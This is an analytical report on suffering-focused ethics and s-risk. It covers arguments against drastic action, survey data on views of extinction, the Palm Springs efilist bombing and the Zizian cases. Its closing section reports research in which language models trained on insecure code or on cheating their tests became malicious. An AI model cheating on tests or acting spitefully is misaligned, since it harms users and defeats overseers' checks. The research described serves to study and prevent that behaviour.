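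Doubt about values matters as well as doubt about facts. Tomasik observes that he would have held other people's moral views if his genes or circumstances had been different, and that he might still come to share them. When Carl Shulman urged him to cooperate with people who had other values, he resisted at first and only later decided that Shulman was right. If he had done something irreversible before then, he would have acted on a view he later rejected.

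In the 2017 discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai took this reasoning further and argued for keeping civilisation going until people understand ethics much better. If civilisations like ours turned out to increase suffering, he argued, a well-designed AI could work that out and act accordingly. Christiano objected that, for those who care only about suffering, adding another civilisation that hates suffering is bad, because he thought most s-risks arise when such hatred gives others a reason to threaten a civilisation with suffering. Dai found it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could easily justify waiting, but not for someone fully committed to a suffering-focused view.

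Tomasik doubts the value of waiting, because it helps only if later generations do the right thing. He expects that people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. This is a fair objection to assuming that the future will correct today's mistakes. But it is a reason to make later generations wiser and more compassionate, which is how Tomasik uses it, and he prefers that to trying to prevent the future.

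### If the odds were good

Every reason given so far against drastic action depends on facts that could have been different. If success were 99% certain, an attempt would reduce expected suffering unless failure multiplied that suffering by 100 or more. If nobody survived, there would be no backlash and nobody to make a deal with. A person who knew better than everyone else would do harm by deferring to them. None of these reasons applies to Smart's ruler, whose weapon is painless and never fails. A critic can therefore say that these arguments only show that ending the world is impractical, and that a suffering-focused person who relies on them would have to favour it if it became practical.

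When S is astronomical, the deaths an attack would cause hardly affect the sum, and a slightly more hopeful guess about p or f is enough to reverse the conclusion. People should not decide whether to kill based on a number they could easily have guessed differently.

Part of the case for firm rules is that people can act only on their belief that they are in the rare situation where a drastic act would help, and that belief can usually be wrong even when their judgement is good. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is of this kind, and a careful person recognises it 99% of the time and mistakes an ordinary situation for it 1% of the time. In a million situations, this person will identify about 99 real exceptions and mistake about 9,999 ordinary situations for exceptions. Their belief that a drastic act would help will then be correct about once in a hundred times, even though their judgement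 is 99% accurate. These numbers are invented, but most such beliefs will be wrong whenever real exceptions are much rarer than mistakes.

Failed attempts have astronomical stakes too, since each could make an s-risk more likely, so one success that prevents astronomical suffering would not necessarily be worth a hundred failures. A 1% error rate is also generous. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* warns that a hidden wish for status can distort altruistic motives and draw people towards highly visible, heroic projects of their own. DiGiovanni worries about what happens when people with suffering-focused views are determined to reduce as much suffering as they can but rely on a flawed model of the world. Saving the universe from endless torment is about as heroic as a project can be, so anyone who feels called to do it has particular reason to distrust themselves.

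For such cases, Tomasik recommends what Yudkowsky calls ethical injunctions, rules that people keep even when breaking them seems to lead to a better result. Tomasik's own rule against trampling on other people's values is fairly weak, because every choice upsets somebody. He says the rules against lying and stealing are stronger, and a rule against killing would presumably be stronger still. Utilitarians can accept such rules. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Bostrom and colleagues point out that rule consequentialists could treat deference to the group as a real moral principle, while other people could treat it as a useful guide.

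Knutsson objected to Hare that utilitarians should calculate precisely when the stakes are high. The risk of mistaking an ordinary situation for an exception is a fairly good reply, because mistakes also do more harm when the stakes are high, and high-stakes situations tend to be new, which is when calculations are least reliable. But if a strict negative utilitarian really were in the position of Smart's ruler, and could know it, the theory would still imply that they should use the weapon.

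Only a moral claim that doesn't depend on results can rule out killing people with a painless weapon that never fails. People have a right not to be killed or denied a say over their future, and using such a weapon would violate it. If enough suffering can override that right, would-be killers also need to distrust their own judgment. They have to be sure that the exception applies, and they have usually reached that conclusion alone, without asking any of the people who would die.

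## Surveys and psychology of views on suffering and harm

Most people have never heard of negative utilitarianism, but they can say how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 people questions of this kind in nine experiments. Mogensen, who devised the threshold proof, also worked on the study.

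### How much happiness people ask for

In the first experiment, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love, while the rest always feel as if someone is torturing them. On average, participants said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. Other participants imagined that everyone spends part of their life in each state, and they said 75% of the time would have to be happy. On the weighted formula H − kS, three happy people for every tortured one would make k about 3.

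But torture may simply be more intense than falling in love, in which case a total utilitarian would also ask for a happy majority. The researchers therefore showed another 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The average percentage of happy people they required depended on how strong the feelings were:

| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
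|---|---|---|
| **Extreme happiness** | 72% | 62% |
| **Mild happiness** | 82% | 65% |

Participants took intensity into account, but they can't have been adding up points on the scale. If mild feelings count as 1 and extreme ones as 100, a total utilitarian would accept a world of extreme happiness and mild suffering if 1% of its people were happy, but would require more than 99% in a world of mild happiness and extreme suffering. Participants required a far larger share of happy people than this in the first case and a far smaller share in the second. Many of them may simply have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people, so it would be unwise to infer an exact exchange rate between happiness and suffering from these figures.

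A further experiment, with 278 people, controlled for intensity more directly by specifying that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equally strong, and that the people in the imaginary world would themselves consider an hour of each, taken together, to be neutral. Participants still asked for about 61% happiness on average, which makes k roughly 1.5. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, weighing happiness and suffering almost equally. Others who gave suffering more weight pulled the average up. A strict negative utilitarian would have to answer 100%, and the average doesn't show how many people did.

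The extra weight on suffering disappeared when people were asked about adding someone new. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people who feel neither good nor bad, and then to rate the effect of adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, the average rating was 1.06 points above neutral for the happy person and 0.92 below for the unhappy one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to count for more. They also describe earlier work by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15% of participants thought that a future child's suffering mattered to a couple's decision to have it but that the child's happiness did not. This view is the strict form of the Asymmetry, which many philosophers find intuitive.

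In another of Spears's studies, however, 69% of people preferred a smaller population to a larger one if everyone's life was bad, but only 35% preferred the larger population if everyone's life was good. Some participants mentioned overpopulation, which may explain part of the gap. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, a preference hardly any philosopher would defend. They paid more attention to total welfare when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

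The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the public's views, on average, support giving priority to preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Weighting suffering 1.5 times as heavily as happiness does give people somewhat more reason to do this than a total utilitarian has, but it gives them very little reason to want the world to end. At that weight, an empty world is better only if the future would contain more than two-thirds as much suffering as happiness.

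### How people judge extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
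| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

About 42 people across the three samples called extinction good. Some may have been thinking of suffering, but others may have been thinking of the environment, or answered carelessly or as a joke, as a few respondents to any online survey do. Someone with Benatar's views could also choose "good" and still reject killing. Most participants assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that caused a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they judged both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

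Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public shares Parfit's view that killing the last survivors makes the greatest difference. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. As Parfit had predicted, most people disagreed with him. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

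The researchers then showed variations of the scenario to other participants, a total of 1,251 in Britain and 855 in the United States. The table shows the share who found the final step worse.

| Version of the scenario | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
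| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long utopia | 77% | 67% |

All of these differences from the basic version are statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and forget the future unless something reminds them of it. A short reminder about the long term doubled the British figure. Schubert (2019), in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, infers that public views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have never thought much about the question.

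The utopia in the last row has no wars, crime or sadness. None of the versions described a future full of misery, so the experiment can't show how many people would prefer extinction to an s-risk. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was, with a correlation of 0.51. These people might well judge extinction less harshly if they came to expect a dreadful future, but a correlation can't establish that.

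Schubert and colleagues also used an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who saw the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found the final step worse. These people are much more troubled by extinction than the public is. But the sample excluded anyone whose main cause was preventing suffering, so we can't infer anything about suffering-focused people from this figure.

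### Does concern for others go with accepting harm?

A person can care deeply about strangers and still refuse to hurt anyone for their sake. For years psychologists had trouble distinguishing concern for strangers from willingness to harm, because they studied utilitarian thinking mainly through trolley problems, in which killing one person saves several. Someone might approve of the killing because they care about the people it saves, or because killing doesn't bother them much.

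Guy Kahane and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018 to measure impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. People rate their agreement with nine statements. Five measure impartial beneficence, which is how far a person values the greatest overall welfare no matter who receives it. One is that people must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody's life in an emergency. The other four measure instrumental harm, which is willingness to accept harm for the sake of overall welfare. One is about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, and another is about using political oppression for a short period to secure everyone's happiness. The statement about oppression comes close to the reasoning of a developer who wants to seize control.

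Kahane and colleagues found that impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm were largely independent in the general public. Someone's devotion to the welfare of strangers therefore predicts very little about whether they would sacrifice anybody. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm, while people with mild psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm. If the same holds for people who fear s-risks, those most distressed by suffering need not be the ones most willing to do harm.

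In a sample of moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely associated. Studying utilitarianism may lead people to accept both because the theory joins them, or people who already accept both may be drawn to the theory. A developer who has spent years reading about population ethics may resemble the philosophers more than the public, so the reassuring result might not apply. The scale also has no item that gives suffering more weight than happiness, so a total utilitarian and a negative utilitarian could both score high on it while disagreeing about whether the world should exist.

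In discussing their results, Caviola and colleagues note that people can consider one state of the world better than another and still think it wrong to choose the better one. They cite a pilot study in which the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people about an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and 13 of them said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. The sample is far too small to establish much, and the benefit was pleasure. Would-be attackers would say that they were preventing pain, and some of the 14 might have pressed a button that did that.

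Research on moral conviction gives more cause for concern. A moral conviction is an attitude that a person holds as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom. In 2018, Marlon Mooijman and colleagues published a study of the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed the death of a man in police custody. They found that hours with more moral language on Twitter preceded hours with more arrests. In experiments, people were also more willing to endorse violence at a protest when they saw the issue in moral terms, especially if they believed that others shared their values.

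The last condition matters for small groups who discuss s-risk mostly with one another. But the study is about protests. Arrests depend on the actions of police as well as protesters, and approving of a violent protest in a questionnaire is very different from planning an attack. Strong moral conviction is also extremely common, and nearly everyone who has it, including people who abhor factory farming or abortion, never attacks anyone.

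### What is known about AI professionals

The circulating estimates of how many AI developers would accept human extinction come from one person's impressions. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2024 that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed comfortable with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1% of AI developers felt this way, and perhaps as many as 10%. He called this attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a successor species that replaces humanity.

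*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay arguing that utilitarians at AI companies threaten humanity, quotes more specific estimates from Critch: about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to humans, and about 5% because they think AI will be fitter to survive. If no one belongs to both groups, these add up to 15%, more than the upper limit he gave in 2024 for successionists of every kind. He may have changed his mind, or the groups may overlap. Neither set of numbers comes from a random sample, and people who want to talk about the end of humanity may be especially likely to seek out a researcher known for worrying about it.

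AI Frontiers reads too much into the 10% figure when it uses it as evidence that utilitarian logic is common among the industry's leaders. Critch's estimate covers AI professionals in general, most of whom are not leaders, and a person can think AI will be morally superior because it will be wiser or more honest than people. In 2024 he listed several attitudes that lead to successionism, including selfishness, hatred of humanity, romantic attachment to AI and a tendency to regard AI systems as humanity's children. The list did not include a desire to prevent suffering. Some of his 10% may hold suffering-focused views, but neither of his estimates measures how many.

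Formal surveys of AI experts have concentrated on respondents' expectations rather than their values. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, nearly all of them saw questions that mentioned human extinction. Half the respondents to one such question put the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of this framing from people who think that talk of speculative disasters distracts from the harm AI already does.

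The question is of limited use for studying s-risk because it groups very different futures together. Loss of power includes both humans living comfortably as an AI's pets and humans whom an AI keeps alive to torment. Another question in the survey covered outcomes as bad as extinction, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave these at least a 10% chance. Researchers worried about astronomical suffering could have included it in their answers, but the results don't show whether any did.

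A smaller survey in February 2026 has the same limitation. It did not ask respondents to estimate the chance of astronomical suffering, or whether anyone would break the law to prevent it. The 59 respondents were leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One remarked that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Asked where the field should spend more, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to take over.

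At least one questionnaire separated extinction from suffering, defining human extinction as a "negative" outcome and human suffering as an "extremely negative" one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered it in a passage reproduced by If Anyone Builds It in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He put one of the probabilities at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but he thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently. This is one person's opinion, and it covers only human suffering, not the suffering of any programs the AI might create.

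### From answers to acts

Even in a questionnaire, people often don't draw the conclusion their stated beliefs seem to support. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become society's highest priority. Some of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This exercise lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so more participants believed extinction was already likely enough for its prevention to come first. But it hardly changed how they preferred to divide resources between preventing extinction and causes such as health care and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.54 without the exercise and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment with 568 people, a short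 course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change priorities either.

This suggests that an argument for extreme action would not change most people's behaviour, even if they accepted its premises. But the experiments lasted minutes, and the participants had no particular commitment to the subject. Someone who has thought about s-risk for ten years and chosen a career because of it has already shown an unusual willingness to act on an argument.

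Averages are also a poor guide to acts that a single person can carry out. The unilateralist's curse implies that the danger depends on the most extreme judgement in the group, and a survey may miss the person who holds it. If one AI developer in a thousand would sabotage a project to prevent astronomical suffering, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 6% chance of including such a person, who would have good reason to lie. Even if 5% of developers would do it, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Larger samples can produce more false positives than real cases. At a rate of one in a thousand, a survey of 1,000 developers would include about one real saboteur, but if 1% of the others misread the question or ticked the wrong box, about ten harmless people would look like saboteurs too.

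## Violence linked to beliefs about ending suffering

A survey can easily miss the rare person who would kill to end suffering, so most evidence about such people comes from past violence. Two recent American cases are relevant. In May 2025, a man who thought all life should end bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The other case involves a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, which formed on the edge of the community concerned about AI risk. Prosecutors have charged several of its members over deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. Neither case involved a frontier AI developer, and only the Palm Springs case shows much sign of being motivated by ideas about ending suffering.

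### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a bomb outside the American Reproductive Centers clinic. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic said its stored eggs and embryos had survived. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) reports that in early June US authorities arrested a man they suspected of supplying materials for the bomb. He died in custody before any trial.

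Bartkus was an efilist, someone who believes that all sentient life, including animals, should end because living things suffer. Gary Mosher, an American YouTuber who posts as Inmendham, coined the term from "life" spelled backwards. The idea appeared in the late 2000s and stayed almost entirely online, where most of its followers gathered around a few influencers. Pozzoli says nobody had previously linked efilism to extremist violence, though some prominent efilists had excused or called for violence, often against pregnant women.

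Antinatalists make the much smaller claim that people should not have children, which does not require wanting anyone dead. Benatar, the best-known antinatalist philosopher, rejects killing, and Baumgartner (2025) notes in *Killing for Nothing* that Benatar has vehemently denied any association with the movement's more fascist elements. Writers disagree about what "promortalist" means. Baumgartner calls Bartkus a promortalist, meaning someone who thinks sentient beings are better off dying sooner rather than later, whether or not they consent. Pozzoli uses the word for people who think it desirable to cease to exist but oppose harming others, and therefore classes Bartkus as an efilist, although Bartkus used the two terms interchangeably. Under either label, Bartkus had abandoned Benatar's condition that people choose for themselves.

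Efilists and strict negative utilitarians agree that an empty world would be best. But negative utilitarians have to judge each act by its effect on total suffering, whereas efilists start with the end of life as their goal. The bombing was wrong by the negative utilitarians' test, because it hurt four people, terrified others and left a family to grieve, and there is no sign that it prevented any births. Academic defenders of negative utilitarianism also treat the world destruction argument as an objection they need to answer.

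### Why he did it

The FBI said that Bartkus acted "with nihilistic ideations". Baumgartner places the attack in a category that US officials call nihilistic violent extremism, which also includes online networks whose members admire school shooters and hope for the collapse of society. Baumgartner also cites Marc-André Argentino, a Canadian extremism researcher, who observes that efilists believe in a moral duty to eliminate suffering. This belief is hard to reconcile with the label, since nihilists don't believe in moral duties.

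If Bartkus was a nihilist in the strict sense, his attack has little to do with suffering-focused ethics, but if he meant what he said about suffering, he is a clear example of someone who acted violently on such a view. The evidence is mixed. He gave moral reasons and chose a target that fitted them, since a fertility clinic represents reproduction. But he also recommended transcripts that he attributed to the gunman who murdered children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. The speaker in them sympathises with efilists out of hatred of life and shows no concern for anyone living it.

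Pozzoli thinks publicity was central to the attack. Bartkus knew that hardly anyone had heard of efilism. He tried to livestream the attack, and he prepared a website and a recording for people who would look him up afterwards. In this material he addressed fellow efilists and argued with opponents. In Pozzoli's view, Bartkus needed strangers to believe both that the bombing followed logically from an ideology and that he belonged among well-known attackers, so he copied those attackers' habits, including their question-and-answer format.

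If Pozzoli is right, the attacker's own explanation is weak evidence of why he acted. He was writing for an audience and had good reason to make himself look more consistent than he was.

Bartkus also intended to die. News outlets reported that a close friend of his had died a few weeks earlier and that he had written about how badly the loss affected him. Neither Baumgartner nor Pozzoli discusses the bereavement, though Baumgartner asks why vulnerable people turn to ideas that devalue life. A person in despair may adopt the view that life is a mistake because it matches how they already feel. If Bartkus did so, efilism may have determined where he went and whom he hurt without being the reason he wanted to die. Most people in despair, including those who doubt life is worth living, never harm anyone else.

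### What the attack did for efilism

The bombing could not have brought the end of life measurably closer, and Bartkus seems to have known that. He meant it to publicize his views, and its only possible benefit, by his own standards, was to persuade people. So the calculations a developer might make about the chance of ending all suffering don't describe his case very well.

Bartkus's attack backfired as publicity for efilism. He had accused social media companies of censoring efilists, and by the following month Reddit had banned the r/efilism forum, whose rules had forbidden violent speech. Pozzoli suspects that the moderators wrote those rules partly to avoid trouble with Reddit. The ban also deprived peaceful members of the forum.

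The damage reached people who had never endorsed efilism. Baumgartner's article presents Benatar's antinatalism as the start of a progression through efilism to Bartkus. Baumgartner makes clear that Benatar wants nothing to do with extremists, but a reader who had never heard of Benatar would still first encounter his argument in an article about a bomber. Tomasik feared this kind of association for people who try to reduce suffering.

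### Who the Zizians are

Much about the Zizians is disputed, including their name. According to AP's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026), Ziz LaSota, whom authorities describe as the group's apparent leader, avoids that name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI. She joined the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason more clearly and often worry about AI. Courthouse News' *Judge continues trial of two radical ‘Zizian’ followers for attempted murder* (2025) reports roughly ten known members of her group. They lived on boats for a time and later in converted box trucks. Several had worked or interned at technology companies, but there are no reports that they worked on frontier AI models.

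LaSota and her friends were strict vegans and anarchists who believed that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. They soon fell out with two organisations at the centre of the rationalist community, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. They accused the organisations of discriminating against transgender women and of ignoring animals in the effort to make AI friendly to humans. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside one of the Center's events. Afterwards, an anonymous critic from the community coined the name "Zizians".

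### Charges and convictions

Police and journalists connect six deaths with the group. By December 2026 no court had convicted anyone over any of them.

| When and where | Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged | Response or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, with her murder and the attempted murder of their landlord, Curtis Lind | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty; trial planned for January 2027 |
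| December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, with murder, burglary and conspiracy | She denies any involvement |
| January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, with murder | He pleaded not guilty |
| January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut, with Maland's murder | Youngblut pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

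Two of the six were group members shot by other people. Lind said he shot Borhanian in self-defense during an attack that nearly killed him. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with her murder, arguing that they were responsible for her death because they had taken part in the attack. In late 2025 the judge suspended Dao's case over medical problems and doubts about competence to stand trial, as Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reported.

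The Pennsylvania charges are the most recent. In WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* (2026), the district attorney concedes that he has no "smoking gun" and says his case rests on many smaller pieces of evidence collected over years. He also says Zajko did not act alone, but he has not identified anyone else involved.

In Vermont the defence disputes how the shooting began. Officials originally said that agents stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. According to court records, Youngblut then allegedly opened fire without warning. *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (NEPM, 2026) describes a filing in which Youngblut's lawyer says that agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided, more than half an hour into the stop, to remove the pair from the car by force. *‘If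 you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reports that a hearing in September was the first in over a year, and that the judge was unhappy with how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence.

LaSota faces no charge over any of the deaths. She is charged federally with possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice, and has pleaded not guilty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Zizians and the Second Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of a March ruling in which the judge rejected her argument that the law itself is unconstitutional. About a week of legal argument followed, then months of delay because her lawyer doubted that she was competent to stand trial. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that LaSota took over her own defence in November. Pennsylvania has also charged her with obstructing the investigation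 into the Zajkos' deaths.

The closest any case has come to a conviction is a no contest plea to misdemeanour charges, entered in 2026 by one of the four people police arrested at the 2019 protest. That person says they cut off contact with the others in 2022, before the first death. No report links that person to the killings.

### How far s-risk mattered

LaSota's own account makes it hard to argue that the Zizians killed because they feared astronomical suffering. She wrote that by 2012 she had sided with "team human" and not "team negative utilitarian". She evidently knew the case for preferring that humanity not continue, and says she rejected it.

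Her statement doesn't settle the matter, because she was describing her views in 2012, ten years before the first death, and she can't speak for the others. Ideas close to s-risk certainly circulated in the group. Its members cared intensely about animal suffering and complained that AI researchers were ignoring animals. This resembles a worry common among people who study s-risks, that AI with present-day human values could make cruelty to animals permanent. LaSota's circle was also preoccupied with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it.

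But the people who died had nothing to do with building AI, and if the prosecutors' allegations are true, the killings arose from more ordinary circumstances. Dao, Leatham and Borhanian were two days from eviction when someone attacked their landlord, Lind. Prosecutors allege that Snyder killed Lind just over two years later to stop him testifying about that attack (Hopkins, 2025). Zajko had become estranged from her parents, and the district attorney has hardly mentioned ideology when speaking to the press about her. The Vermont shooting followed a traffic stop that Youngblut and Bauckholt did not seek.

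In court, the defendants talk mostly about persecution. Leatham has repeatedly shouted that her prosecution is part of a plan for the genocide of transgender people. In WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), Zajko blames a tyrannical government and says that police arrested her and her friends to keep them from clearing Youngblut. LaSota's former lawyer told the court that she had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. People say different things in jail from what they said before it, so these statements don't prove what the defendants were thinking in 2022. Still, the public record of these cases contains very little about astronomical suffering.

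### Other explanations

Isolation is one factor. Bauckholt, a maths graduate who had worked as a trader in New York, stopped speaking to friends in the autumn of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024. An employee of the Center for Applied Rationality said LaSota sought out recruits who were vulnerable and alone. Once they had moved into trucks and rented rooms with people who shared their outlook, few outsiders were left to tell them a plan was mad.

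Group pressure may have contributed more to the violence. LaSota promoted a form of sleep deprivation that she thought would strengthen people's commitment, and exhausted people are easier to lead. The research on moral conviction found that people were readier to endorse violence when they believed others shared their values, and people who live with fellow believers get that reassurance every day. However, LaSota denies leading a cult, and the known members' legal situations differ. Daniel Blank, whom police arrested alongside LaSota and Zajko, faces no murder charge, and his lawyer has argued that a court should not detain him because of whom he associated with.

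Unusually, this group is attached to absolute decision rules. In 2010 Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory, which deals with choices that other people can predict. One lesson readers take from it is never to give in to blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to refuse. The reasoning is sound, but refusing is the better policy only if it deters enough threats. Suppose 100 people might threaten you, you can pay each of them off for 1, and you lose 10 each time someone carries out a threat. Paying everybody costs 100. If your reputation for refusing deters 95 of them, you lose 50 to the other five, so refusing is better. If it deters only 80, you lose 200 to the other 20, so paying would have been better.

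So the policy depends on deterrence. It fails completely against a sheriff with an eviction order, who will come regardless of the tenant's reputation and bring more officers if the tenant fights. LaSota and her friends reportedly extended the idea from blackmail to all sorts of perceived wrongs and social norms. The theory doesn't require that extension or recommend violence. How much this reasoning contributed to any of the deaths is guesswork. Swearing never to yield, whatever the consequences, is nearly the opposite of the mistake to expect from a developer who fears s-risk, who might be carried away by a calculation of consequences.

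### What the two cases have in common

Bartkus saw terrible suffering in having children, and the Zizians saw it in eating meat. Most people regard both as normal, and Bartkus and the Zizians concluded that this majority was wilfully blind. Pozzoli notes that Bartkus presented efilism as a truth available only to a few, which "the system" was hiding. LaSota's circle came to think much the same about the leaders of the AI-safety organisations that had excluded them. People who hold such a view expect criticism and so have a reason to ignore it.

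Bartkus's beliefs explain why he chose a fertility clinic. He didn't know the people he hurt, and hardly anyone would bomb such a clinic without some belief about birth. The Zizians' beliefs about animals and AI, however, don't explain why anyone would attack Curtis Lind, who was their landlord, or the Zajkos, who were the parents of one of them.

Bartkus also wanted a wide audience, whereas the conduct that the authorities attribute to the Zizians is mostly secretive. They allege that LaSota faked her death in 2022 to evade charges and that Snyder silenced a witness. However, Snyder later used a jail telephone to dictate a letter to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that criminals shouldn't be rewarded with an audience, a policy that would also have denied Bartkus most of what he wanted.

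The Bartkus case is better established than the Zizian case. Nobody seriously doubts that Bartkus carried out the bombing, though he died before a court could examine his motives. All accounts of what the Zizians did remain allegations.

### What case reports can establish

Bartkus is a counterexample to the claim that no one who believes life should end because of suffering would ever resort to violence. He is an imperfect example, given his despair and desire for attention, but his case shows that this belief can lead to a bombing. He held the belief as a follower of efilism, and AI had no part in what led him to violence.

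The share of efilists who turn to violence is unknown because nobody has counted how many people hold the belief. One attack since the late 2000s would be a rate of one in 1,000 if there have been 1,000 efilists in that time, and one in 100,000 if there have been 100,000. Even an exact count would leave the rate very uncertain, because one attack is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run average of anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks over the same period.

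Studying only attackers can't show whether a belief raises the risk of violence. Reporters and police search an attacker's writings for an ideology and usually find one, but they have no reason to search the writings of a lonely, grieving efilist who never attacks anyone. To measure the risk, a researcher would need to compare people who hold the belief with people in similar circumstances who don't, and nobody has done this for efilism or for fear of s-risks.

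The causes of violence are even harder to separate among the Zizians. Roughly ten people shared the same unusual beliefs and perhaps a leader. Many of them also had insecure housing, lost sleep, broke with their friends and came to distrust the police after the 2019 arrests. If the same few people experienced all of these factors, their histories aren't enough to determine which factors mattered, or whether the beliefs would have been harmless without the others.

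The evidence is also preliminary, and much of it comes from prosecutors, defence lawyers and former acquaintances, none of whom are neutral. The trial over the 2022 attack in Vallejo, if it goes ahead in January 2027, would let lawyers test some of it under cross-examination for the first time. But the jury could decide who attacked Lind without deciding what Dao and Leatham believed about suffering.

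## What s-risk researchers and AI developers have said and done

Neither of those cases of violence involved an organisation that works on s-risk. The two main s-risk organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, are both small. Their staff think about the worst possible futures for a living. If that were enough to push people into extreme action, we should see some sign of it in what these groups do.

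### Research on malice and threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent work, described in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), includes research on how language models come to act like malicious characters. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes turns malicious in unrelated conversations. Staff at the Center helped write the original paper on this effect, called emergent misalignment. They later showed that it can also appear when a model learns to cheat on the tests that score its work, and even when the training data contain no bad behaviour.

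They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers train a model on flawed examples but add an instruction that explicitly asks for the flaw. The model then tends to learn to show the flaw only when asked, so it mostly disappears when the instruction is removed. Anthropic found that this works against the malicious behavior that models develop from learning to cheat.

The Center cares about malice because a spiteful AI would cause suffering on purpose. In work not yet published, it has studied whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only if another loses.

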